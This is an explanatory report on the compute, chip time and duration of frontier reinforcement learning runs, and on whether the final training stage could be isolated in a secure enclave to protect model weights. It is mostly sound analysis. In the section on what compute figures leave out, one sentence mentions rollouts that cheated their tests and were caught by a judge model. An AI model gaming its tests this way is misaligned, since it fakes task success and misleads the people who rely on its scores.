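# How large and long frontier reinforcement learning runs have become, and what isolating them would require

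## Reinforcement learning as the last stage of training, and the idea of isolating it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, apply RL near the end of training. It therefore produces the version of the model that a company sells or uses, which is also the version a spy would most like to copy. One idea for protecting advanced models is therefore to leave the early, enormous stage of training in ordinary data centres and run only the last stage in a small, heavily guarded facility with no connection to the outside. This idea is attractive if the last stage is small, but RL has been growing quickly.

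### From pretraining to the RL loop

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training is the search for good weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software measures how far those probabilities were from the token that actually came next, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over trillions of tokens occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant and solves long problems unreliably.

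Everything the developer does to the weights after that is post-training. Some of it is still imitation, with the model learning from examples of good answers. Most of it is now RL, where there is no text to imitate and the model generates its own training material in a loop:

1. A copy of the current model receives a task and works on it. One attempt, with all its reasoning and any use of tools, is a rollout.
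2. An environment responds to the model's actions and scores the result. For a programming task the environment might be a sandboxed computer holding some faulty code and a set of tests, and the score might be the share of tests that pass.
3. A trainer, meaning a separate job with its own copy of the weights, works out from the scored rollouts how to change the weights.
4. The new weights go back to the copies that produce rollouts, and the loop starts again.

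The third step is easier to see with numbers. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explain it through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Under GRPO the model answers the same question several times, anywhere from a handful of attempts to hundreds, and each attempt earns a reward. The trainer then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

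advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The trainer makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore want tasks near the limit of what the model can do. Patel and AJ report that one stage of RL for Alibaba's Qwen model used fewer than 4,000 questions, but each had to be as hard as possible while staying within the model's range, and finding such questions took a great deal of computing.

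Two features of the loop matter for isolating it. It requires a lot of inference, which means running a model to produce output, because every update needs many rollouts. It also slows down as tasks get longer, because the trainer has to wait for the results, and a task that involves operating a computer can take several hours. The environments add a third kind of hardware to those used for training and inference, since most of them run on servers with ordinary processors and no AI chips.

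While the loop runs, the developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. An RL run is one continuous job from a starting checkpoint to a final one. The RL phase is all the RL a base model undergoes before a release and may consist of several runs.

### Why the last checkpoint is the one to steal

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. RAND, the American policy research organisation, compared the two costs in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Published estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes the same comparison. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip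 memory, concludes that a competitor could serve a stolen model to customers at negligible extra cost.

If someone steals a model, lost revenue is the developer's smaller worry. Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres, that the developer also loses any say over who uses the model and for what, and that the thief can remove the safety training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites experiments in which a little further training, or fine-tuning, easily removed a model's safeguards.

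Model weights are easier to guard than the know-how behind a model. They run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out. A transfer of that size is also hard to hide. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes the know-how as spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a glimpse of a screen. A sealed building would therefore protect the weights much better than the know-how, and a thief who has both a base model and the know-how to finish training it is in a strong position.

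A model's most finished checkpoint is usually its most valuable, because it contains the work of every earlier stage and is ready to use. The DeepMind paper recommends protecting every stage in principle, including data and pretraining, but names the weights after post-training as the attacker's likely most immediate target. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing for AI, suggests how much the late stages can add. It estimates that newer RL techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, though it calls the figure rough, and the gain varies by benchmark. However, a rival with a capable RL team of its own might be content with the base model.

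### RAND's security levels

RAND also supplied the scale that most of this debate uses, which has five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs. SL2 stops professionals who attack opportunistically or with moderate effort, and SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders. SL4 is meant for the standard operations of the leading state-backed groups. Under RAND's definition, an SL5 system need only "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

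Beyond the added expense, RAND expects SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than any lower level. At SL5, weights that are not in production use sit on a network with no outside connection, and strict data-transfer rules stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Security also takes precedence over keeping the service running, so an engineer may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. These restrictions would immediately affect researchers who are used to changing code several times a day.

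In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts her task force, concludes that current best practice does not reach SL5 and that, on the present path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI systems automate much of AI research. SL5 is best read as a design target, and specialists disagree about what the top of the scale requires. Some of those RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined great power.

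### Securing everything, or only the end

The direct response to this threat is to build all of frontier AI development to the highest security standard. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) raises the possibility that the United States will soon have to break ground on a fully secure data centre drawing a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) places every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights, including training systems, inside isolated enclaves. Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. A company that paid for one alone, and accepted the slower work inside it, would give its rivals an advantage.

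Some proposals therefore aim to isolate less. Nevo, who also co-wrote the 2024 RAND report, wants the government to begin with small pilot sites that support "inference but not pretraining". These sites would be used to test the technology and train staff, and in an emergency they could hold models found after training to be critical to secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further, with a design for SL5 facilities that hold models already trained. RAND now considers such facilities buildable with proven technology. This differs markedly from its general verdict two years earlier, but it applies to a much narrower job, with fixed software, few connections and hardly anyone allowed to enter.

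Neither plan is entirely clear about where RL belongs. Most of the computation in RL is inference, which would put it inside the secure site. But RL is also training, so the model's weights change with every pass of the loop, and developers keep adjusting the tasks and the code.

The proposal to isolate only the last stage fills that gap. This version is reconstructed from the plans just described, not taken from a published scheme. In outline, a company would pretrain its model in a conventional data centre with good commercial security, perhaps SL3. It would then carry the base checkpoint into an enclave, a physically and electronically isolated facility, and run the RL phase there behind an air gap, with no network connection to the outside. The finished weights would stay in the enclave or travel only to sites with the same protection. An intruder in the conventional data centre could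 still steal the base model, but not the finished one.

Isolating only the last stage of training is cheaper than securing everything, assuming that stage needs only a small part of the total computing. If so, the enclave can be small, which makes it quicker to build, easier to inspect and simpler to supply with power. Fewer staff also have to put up with the restrictions.

### A hundred to one, until 2024

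This assumption was correct for several years. According to Epoch AI, most large language models until recently received about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. As an illustration, Epoch gives figures of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. RL's share was even smaller, since post-training also includes training the model to imitate good answers.

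Even then, isolating the last stage would have left the base model at the less secure site. If finishing a model takes $2 million of computing, a thief who steals the base model also needs only about $2 million of computing to finish it, plus suitable tasks and the skill to use them. A small last stage makes the enclave cheap to build but leaves most of the investment outside it. Protecting more of the investment would require a larger last stage and a more expensive enclave.

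The ratio of pretraining to post-training compute began to shift around September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they learn to do so largely through RL on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. Epoch AI found that tripling post-training compute now brought at least as much benefit as tripling pretraining compute. When post-training was one per cent of the budget, tripling it added little to the total, so companies had a strong incentive to do so repeatedly. In Epoch AI's illustration, the same $2 million of post-training would now give GPT-4.5's performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining. This lowers the ratio from 100 to 1 to 10 to 1 without any increase in spending on RL.

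Companies did spend more on RL, though not all at once. In June 2025, Patel and AJ wrote that laboratories still generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining, but they expected that spending to grow substantially. A month later, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with RL on the scale of pretraining. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run, but scaling up RL also takes many experiments beforehand, which are slower and more expensive on large models. If those experiments use weights nearly as good as the final ones, they may have to move into the enclave too.

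Suppose pretraining occupies 50,000 chips for 100 days, or 5 million chip-days, and RL uses the chips equally efficiently. If pretraining takes 100 times as much compute as RL, the RL stage needs 50,000 chip-days, which 500 chips in a modest server hall could supply in the same 100 days. If the two stages take equal compute, RL needs all 50,000 chips for 100 days. An enclave with 5,000 chips could in theory do the same work, but it would take 1,000 days, and the model would be out of date long before it was ready. The proposal's prospects therefore depend on how much compute the largest RL runs now use, on how much hardware, and for how long.

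## How the compute of a reinforcement learning run is measured

Companies and analysts describe the size of an RL run by the arithmetic it performs, the chip time it uses, its cost in dollars, or its size relative to pretraining. Chip time is the useful measure for an enclave because it determines how many chips the building must hold and for how long. Published figures often use one of the other measures. Converting them to chip time requires an assumption about efficiency, which is much less certain for RL than for pretraining.

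### From arithmetic to chip time

Analysts count arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model performs about 2 FLOP per weight for every token it reads or writes, and about 6 for every token it learns from, under the formula in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those active weights count.

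An outsider can use this formula to estimate the compute of a run that the developer has only partly described. Epoch AI did so for Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights. Its RL stage made 90 updates, each based on eight attempts at each of 64 problems, with perhaps 10,000 tokens per attempt. That makes about 460 million tokens and, at 6 FLOP per weight for each token, roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

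A chip-hour is one chip occupied for one hour, whether it is calculating or waiting. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert to hours of one common model, Nvidia's H100. FLOP and chip-hours are related as follows:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The peak is the chip's top speed, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes to useful arithmetic, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Multiplying chip-hours by an hourly rental price gives the cost in dollars. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, assumes rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so the choice of price alone can change a cost estimate by a factor of two.

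The formula works well for pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives enough detail to check it. Beam has 23.4 billion active weights and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reflection used Nvidia GB300 chips, listed their peak as 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and measured an average utilisation of 18%, so the formula gives 2.3 million chip-hours. Crashes, restarts and other uses of the cluster meant that only 77% of the elapsed time produced lasting progress, which raises the estimate to about 3.0 million. The company actually used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million chip-hours.

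RL's size as a share of pretraining can be calculated in FLOP, chip-hours or dollars, and it also depends on whose pretraining is counted. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a paper on a reasoning model for Cantonese, reports 1,697 chip-hours for its main RL stage and 327 for all its other training. RL looks about five times as large as the other training only because the team started with a model that someone else had pretrained.

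### Why rollouts leave chips underused

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can load some weights from memory and apply them to thousands of tokens at once. When a model writes a rollout, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read the weights again for every new token and spends most of its time waiting for them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates utilisation for an idealised case on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and the chip reads 2 terabytes a second, so the chip can produce about 14 tokens a second. Each token needs 140 billion FLOP. The chip therefore performs 2 trillion FLOP per second out of a possible 312 trillion, a utilisation of 0.6%.

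Developers raise this figure by generating many rollouts at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. But each rollout needs its own working memory for the text so far, and this fills the chip's memory as the rollouts get longer. The rollouts also finish at different times. In one training step that *History Rhymes* (2025) examined, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase while others completed the longest answers. *JigsawRL* (2026) also found chips idle while the model waited for an outside tool to respond.

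A small share of a run's arithmetic can take most of its time if that share runs slowly. Suppose the model learns from every token it generates. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per weight and learning from it takes 6, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. If learning runs at 30% of the hardware's peak speed and generation at 3%, generation takes 77% of the time, and utilisation over the whole run is about 9%.

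In measured runs, generation usually takes most of the time. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of nearly 70% of each step, and *History Rhymes* reports 84% for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model. In *RL in the Wild*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that generation took more than 80% of the time for programming but only 30–40% for some video tasks, in which the model reads a lot and writes little. Utilisation therefore depends on what the developer is teaching the model, and it can change during a run.

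Developers can recover some of the idle time by letting the trainer continue while slow rollouts finish, but the model then learns from attempts by a slightly outdated version of itself. In a small test by Zhou and colleagues, accepting rollouts up to eight versions old cut a run from 52 hours to 34, and accepting older ones brought no further gain. Reflection trained Beam this way. Its median rollout took 12 minutes, but about one update in five included a rollout of more than six hours, and waiting for those to finish would have stalled thousands of chips.

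### How much chip time equal compute needs

Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining. For RL they assume 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix that describes their simulation, and they do not explain the difference. They argue that utilisation is lower for RL because it is largely inference, but they cite no measured run. If RL and pretraining use the same number of FLOP, and each runs at the geometric mean of the two ends of its range, RL needs 2.3 times as many chip-hours as pretraining under the main text's assumption and about seven times as many under the appendix's.

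Some published utilisation figures seem relevant here but measure something else. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that VERL, a widely used program for RL, reports utilisation for the weight updates but not for the generation of rollouts. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia's paper on a family of reasoning models, mentions chip utilisation above 90% in a passage about fitting the model into memory. This is almost certainly not FLOP utilisation, which typically reaches 30–40% in large training runs.

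The same Nvidia paper is a good example of the conversion because it gives chip-hours directly. The main RL run for the largest model, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, took about 140,000 H100-hours on 576 chips, or roughly ten days if all of them ran throughout. At full speed, the chips would have performed 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and arrived at 1.5 × 10²³. At 10%, which is more typical of the ranges above, the figure is 5 × 10²². The choice of peak speed is also debatable, because Nvidia generated the rollouts with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers used to update the weights.

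The choice between chip-hours and FLOP also changes the RL run's size relative to pretraining. Nvidia derived Ultra from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, or 37 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation. The RL run used 0.4% as many chip-hours. It also used 0.4% as many FLOP if its utilisation was 30%, but only about 0.1% if its utilisation was 10%.

A threefold difference hardly matters for a run this small, but it would for a run as large as pretraining. The earlier example of 50,000 chips working for 100 days assumed that RL used the chips as efficiently as pretraining did. If pretraining runs at 30% utilization and RL at 10%, an RL phase with the same FLOP needs 15 million chip-days instead of 5 million. So when a company says its RL used as much compute as pretraining, as xAI said of Grok 4, the size of the facility needed could differ by a factor of three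 or more, depending on whether the company means FLOP or chip-days.

Reflection's RL run for Beam lasted about four weeks on up to 10,500 chips, so it used at most 7.1 million chip-hours, or 2.2 times as many as pretraining. Reflection does not report utilisation for RL. If it was half the pretraining level, RL was about equal to pretraining in arithmetic but about twice as large in chip-hours. Chip-hours are the more useful measure for someone fitting out a building.

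### What the figures leave out

A published total usually covers only the run that worked. The main RL stage in *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 chip-hours, or 2,472 (46% more) with the failed attempts included. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model for Indian languages, lists 763 chip-hours for RL, explicitly excluding tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. Few papers are this clear about what they leave out. The opening summary of the *Beam Model Technical Report* attributes more than 100 million rollouts to four weeks of RL. According to a later chapter, just over 80 million came from the twelve main jobs, and the rest came from trial runs and a separate stage that merged two versions of the model.

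Work by other models is also easy to miss. Before its RL run, Llama-Nemotron Ultra learned from a large collection of machine-written answers, including reasoning by DeepSeek's R1. The 140,000 hours do not include the computing that produced those answers. An enclave might not have to supply it, since a developer can generate such text elsewhere and carry it in. But models that judge the rollouts have to run alongside the training. Nvidia used a second model with 70 billion weights to decide whether answers were correct, and Reflection used a judge model to catch rollouts that had cheated their tests. In Beam's case, the chips for training and rollouts already add up to the reported 10,500, so the judge probably needed additional chips.

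Figures for AI chips leave out almost all of the computing used to run environments. Reflection ran the sandboxed computers for Beam's tasks on a separate fleet spread over more than 20 clusters, two cloud providers and four regions. FLOP and chip-hour counts exclude that fleet, but a real enclave would need an equivalent.

FLOP estimates also leave out idle time by design, and those based on the length of the model's answers miss the model's input. During much of Beam's RL, the new input, such as the results of the model's commands, was longer than the text the model wrote. Chip-hours include both idle time and the time spent processing input. A dollar figure can cover everything, including ordinary processors and failed runs, but only if it comes from a company's accounts. An estimate made by multiplying chip-hours by a price has the same omissions as the chip-hours.

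### Final runs as a share of research spending

Researchers can use company accounts to estimate how much computing is used outside the final run. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development (R&D) with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
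|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the companies' spending on R&D computing went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about nine on other R&D computing, Z.ai about seven, and MiniMax between three and four.

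The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched this spending to models released about a quarter later, since a company pays for training before it releases the model. For most models, they took a FLOP estimate from Epoch AI's database and converted it into dollars with the formula above. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any uncertain FLOP counts.

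The OpenAI figure is older and is based on press reports of documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last months of 2024. According to Epoch AI, the reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. It based its GPT-4.5 estimate on hardware, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

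All three shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the company's share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo research. Z.ai's accounts cover computing rented from other companies but not its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. OpenAI's budget has also roughly tripled since 2025, with about $50 billion committed to computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

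Little can be learned about RL itself from these percentages, because a final run here includes pretraining. Epoch had no disclosed figure for the RL behind OpenAI's first reasoning models, so it assumed that this training took between 1% and 30% of the compute of their base models. The percentages also don't justify multiplying an RL run's compute by ten to allow for experiments, because many experiments use small models that a company could leave outside the enclave. None of the three companies has published what share of its experiments involves weights valuable enough to need protection.

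## What AI companies and analysts have said about frontier runs

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which train many of the most capable models, do not publish the chip-hours or FLOP they use for RL on those models. They have released charts without numbers on the axis, ratios such as "ten times more" and, in xAI's case, one comparison with pretraining. A ratio helps to size an enclave only if someone knows one of its two quantities. Outsiders have tried to estimate at least one of these quantities from rental prices, known hardware and the few comparable models whose developers gave details.

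### OpenAI's o1 and o3

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose with the compute used in RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that accuracy on the chart rises from around 33% to around 66% as compute grows by a factor of about 100. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, so the chart shows the relative increase in compute but not the absolute amount.

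In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players". He wrote that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise spending to "hundreds of millions and billions". He gave no date, and he did not say whether the larger sums would go to a single model or to all of a company's RL. Epoch AI points out that his view of other companies was presumably a guess informed by Anthropic's own data, and that the $0.1 million and $1 million figures may be hypothetical.

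At $2 per H100-hour, $1 million pays for 500,000 hours, which 1,000 chips supply in three weeks, while $300 million pays for 150 million hours, or 50,000 chips for about four months. Epoch AI estimated that "hundreds of millions" of dollars would buy roughly 10²⁶ FLOP by scaling up from DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and $6 million to pretrain. This estimate assumes that RL uses chips as efficiently as DeepSeek's pretraining did, at about 28% of peak speed. If RL ran at 10% of peak speed, $200 million would buy less than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

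Amodei also thought that R1 and o1 "appear to be at similar scale". If he was right, R1's RL compute is a starting point for estimating o1's, and DeepSeek published enough for outsiders to estimate it. In an earlier Epoch AI analysis, Ege Erdil estimated that R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, around 20% of the cost of pretraining V3. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's model is probably larger, since it costs much more to run, and a larger model needs more compute for the same number of tokens. It is also unclear which company trained more efficiently.

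OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after the full version of o1. During the launch livestream it showed another AIME chart, on which the final o3 has ten times the training compute of o1. The presenters did not explain what the axis measured. If it included pretraining, o3 would have taken ten times as much compute as o1 to train overall. Epoch AI argues that the axis almost certainly measured RL alone. The first version of o1 on the chart has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scores around 25% on AIME, a competition that leading models struggled with until late 2024. If o3's training had taken 10²⁶ FLOP in total, that version of o1 would have taken 10²² FLOP, one three-hundredth of what DeepSeek-V3 took to pretrain, and a model trained on so little would do very badly on AIME. OpenAI would also have had to train a series of o1 versions from models that had barely started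 pretraining, which makes no sense as an experiment.

OpenAI's written announcement supports this reading. Under a heading about scaling RL, OpenAI (2025) described "retracing the scaling path—this time in RL" and said it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute. The tenfold increase in RL compute is therefore about as well established as anything in this area, but the starting point is still unknown. Epoch AI notes that outsiders do not know how OpenAI measures training compute for reasoning models, and OpenAI has released nothing on the experiments that preceded the main run.

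Test scores are little help in filling the gap. Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and estimates many of the closed ones from their benchmark results. It gives no figure for o1 or o3, because a reasoning model can raise its score by thinking for longer when it answers. High scores also don't always mean a large RL run. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored impressively after less than 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, but only because it had first learned from answers written by OpenAI's o3-mini.

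Other figures give a rough range for o3's RL compute. If o1 resembled R1, ten times o1's RL compute would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the lower end. For the upper end, Epoch AI counts o3 among models trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute. It lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so o3 took less than 6.3 × 10²⁵ in total. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published by SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o, which Epoch lists at 3.8 × 10²⁵. That leaves at most 2.5 × 10²⁵ for RL. At 10% utilisation, the range is 17 million to 69 million H100-hours.

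Both ends of the range are uncertain. The lower end depends on Amodei's impression of a rival's model, and the upper end on a figure for GPT-4o that Epoch inferred from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models of known size, it missed the true value by an average factor of 2.2. In a 2026 article, Epoch described RL as still a small fraction of the total training cost in the early days of o1 and o3, which favours the lower part of the range.

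### Grok 4 and the claim of equal compute

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a much larger claim on 9 July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the launch announcement, says the company used Colossus, "our 200,000 GPU cluster", to run RL "at pretraining scale". GPUs are the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes. The announcement credits new infrastructure and algorithms that made training six times as efficient, and a large effort to collect tasks with checkable answers in fields beyond mathematics and programming. It gives no FLOP, chip-hours or duration.

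xAI also said that RL compute had risen tenfold, but the comparison changes from one account to the next. The announcement says "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously", without saying by whom. The Information reported the comparison as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3, xAI's previous model. At the launch event, according to R&D World, co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more than any rival model. An error-prone machine transcript of the event, Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), has the same claim. The comparison with Grok 3 deserves the most trust, because xAI knew both numbers. It could only guess at OpenAI's.

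Musk went further at the same event, saying that training had grown by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and again from Grok 3 to Grok 4, a hundredfold increase in all. His colleague Tony Wu then explained that the first increase was in pretraining compute and the second in RL compute. If Grok 3 and Grok 4 each used one unit of pretraining compute, and RL compute grew tenfold from 0.1 units to 1, total training compute grew only about 1.8-fold, from 1.1 units to 2.

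The only detailed public total for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that all of the model's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Epoch started from what it knew about Grok 3's training resources and assumed how much xAI had scaled them up. It warns that the figure is very uncertain because xAI's public statements "are often vague". The total also cannot be used to check xAI's claims, since Epoch derived it largely from them.

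Epoch estimates that the whole training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Its method can also be used to work out how much power a building would need. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Epoch roughly doubles this to cover the rest of the hardware, adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and then takes three quarters of the total because chips rarely run at full power. That gives about 1.3 kilowatts per H100, and 200,000 chips working at once would draw about 256 megawatts.

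The estimate of RL's share of the 246 million hours depends on what xAI meant by "pretraining scale". The table shows three interpretations, assuming that pretraining and RL account for all the hours.

| Meaning of "pretraining scale" | H100-hours for RL | Days on 200,000 chips | Days on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chip-hours | 123 million | 26 | 51 |
| Equal FLOP, with RL at a third of pretraining's utilisation | 185 million | 38 | 77 |
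| Same order of magnitude, with RL at a third of pretraining's chip-hours | 62 million | 13 | 26 |

If xAI counted only the cost of chips, equal spending would mean equal chip-hours. If it also counted the cost of collecting tasks and running environments, RL's share of chip time would be smaller. Equal chip-hours seems the most natural reading, since xAI was describing how it used a cluster, and it would put the chip cost of RL at about $245 million. In that case, spending on RL had reached Amodei's "hundreds of millions" within six months. But xAI has not said which it meant, and "scale" could also have the meaning in the last row.

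It is also doubtful that RL had the whole cluster throughout. In the announcement, xAI named the cluster but did not say that the RL run used all of it. When Ba spoke of putting "all two hundred thousand GPUs" into RL, he was recounting a question the team had asked itself. Musk said the same evening that xAI was already training the next version of its foundation model and would finish within weeks. If that work ran on Colossus, RL did not have all the chips at the end. The time between the two releases does little to narrow the estimates. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and 200,000 chips running from then until the launch of Grok 4 would have supplied about 680 million chip-hours, several times what any row of the table requires.

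Epoch's figures do not fit easily with an equal split of Grok 4's chip time between pretraining and RL. Its list puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Grok 4's pretraining took as much, it would have needed 426 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, far more than Epoch's total of 246 million for all of Grok 4. Using 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast, would halve that to 213 million and leave only 33 million for RL. To fit the pretraining into 123 million hours, half the total, xAI would have had to run the chips at 52% of their 8-bit peak, well above what large runs usually achieve. Either one of the two estimates is wrong, or Grok 4 had less pretraining than Grok 3, or RL took much less than half of the chip time, and the public record is not enough to tell which.

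### GPT-5 a month later

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without disclosing its training compute. Epoch AI concluded that it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first numbered GPT model to use less than its predecessor. In Epoch's account, OpenAI applied as much post-training as it could to a smaller base model before it ran out of time. More post-training would have required more experiments than OpenAI had time or compute for, or more good tasks than it had. Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at programming at the time, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

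If this is right, the size of GPT-5's RL phase depended on deadlines, experiments and the supply of tasks at least as much as on the number of chips. OpenAI had plenty of compute overall, and its spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A company could therefore run a small RL phase one year and a much larger one the next without buying more hardware.

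In a social media thread rather than in its article, Epoch AI gave a median estimate of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for all of GPT-5's training, with RL compute between 10% and 200% of pretraining compute. If the total was at the median, RL took between 4.5 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10% utilisation that is 13 million to 93 million H100-hours, which would take an enclave with 10,000 H100s from 53 days to more than a year. This range is too wide to show whether such an enclave could have trained GPT-5.

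Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for GPT-5, as well as for o1 and o3. If so, the estimate can be narrowed by subtracting Epoch's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o from the median total, which leaves 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for everything added later, or about a third of pretraining. This is well within Epoch's range, but the two totals are rough and similar in size, so an error of 30% in either could double the answer or reduce it to almost nothing.

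Even the claim that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 is less certain than it looks. Epoch's mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so close to the median estimate for GPT-5 that ordinary error could reverse the order. In its later study of R&D spending, Epoch assumed hardware for GPT-4.5 that implies at least 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation, which makes the claim much more convincing. The answer could also depend on whether GPT-5's total should include the compute used to train any larger model that generated training data for it, which Epoch leaves open.

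### Disclosures and estimates in 2026

As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have published any measure of the RL compute of their current models, whether a FLOP count, chip-hours, number of chips, duration or ratio to pretraining. These models include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. xAI's July 2025 announcement is still the clearest statement from any of the four about how their RL compares with pretraining, and it describes a model that is now seventeen months old.

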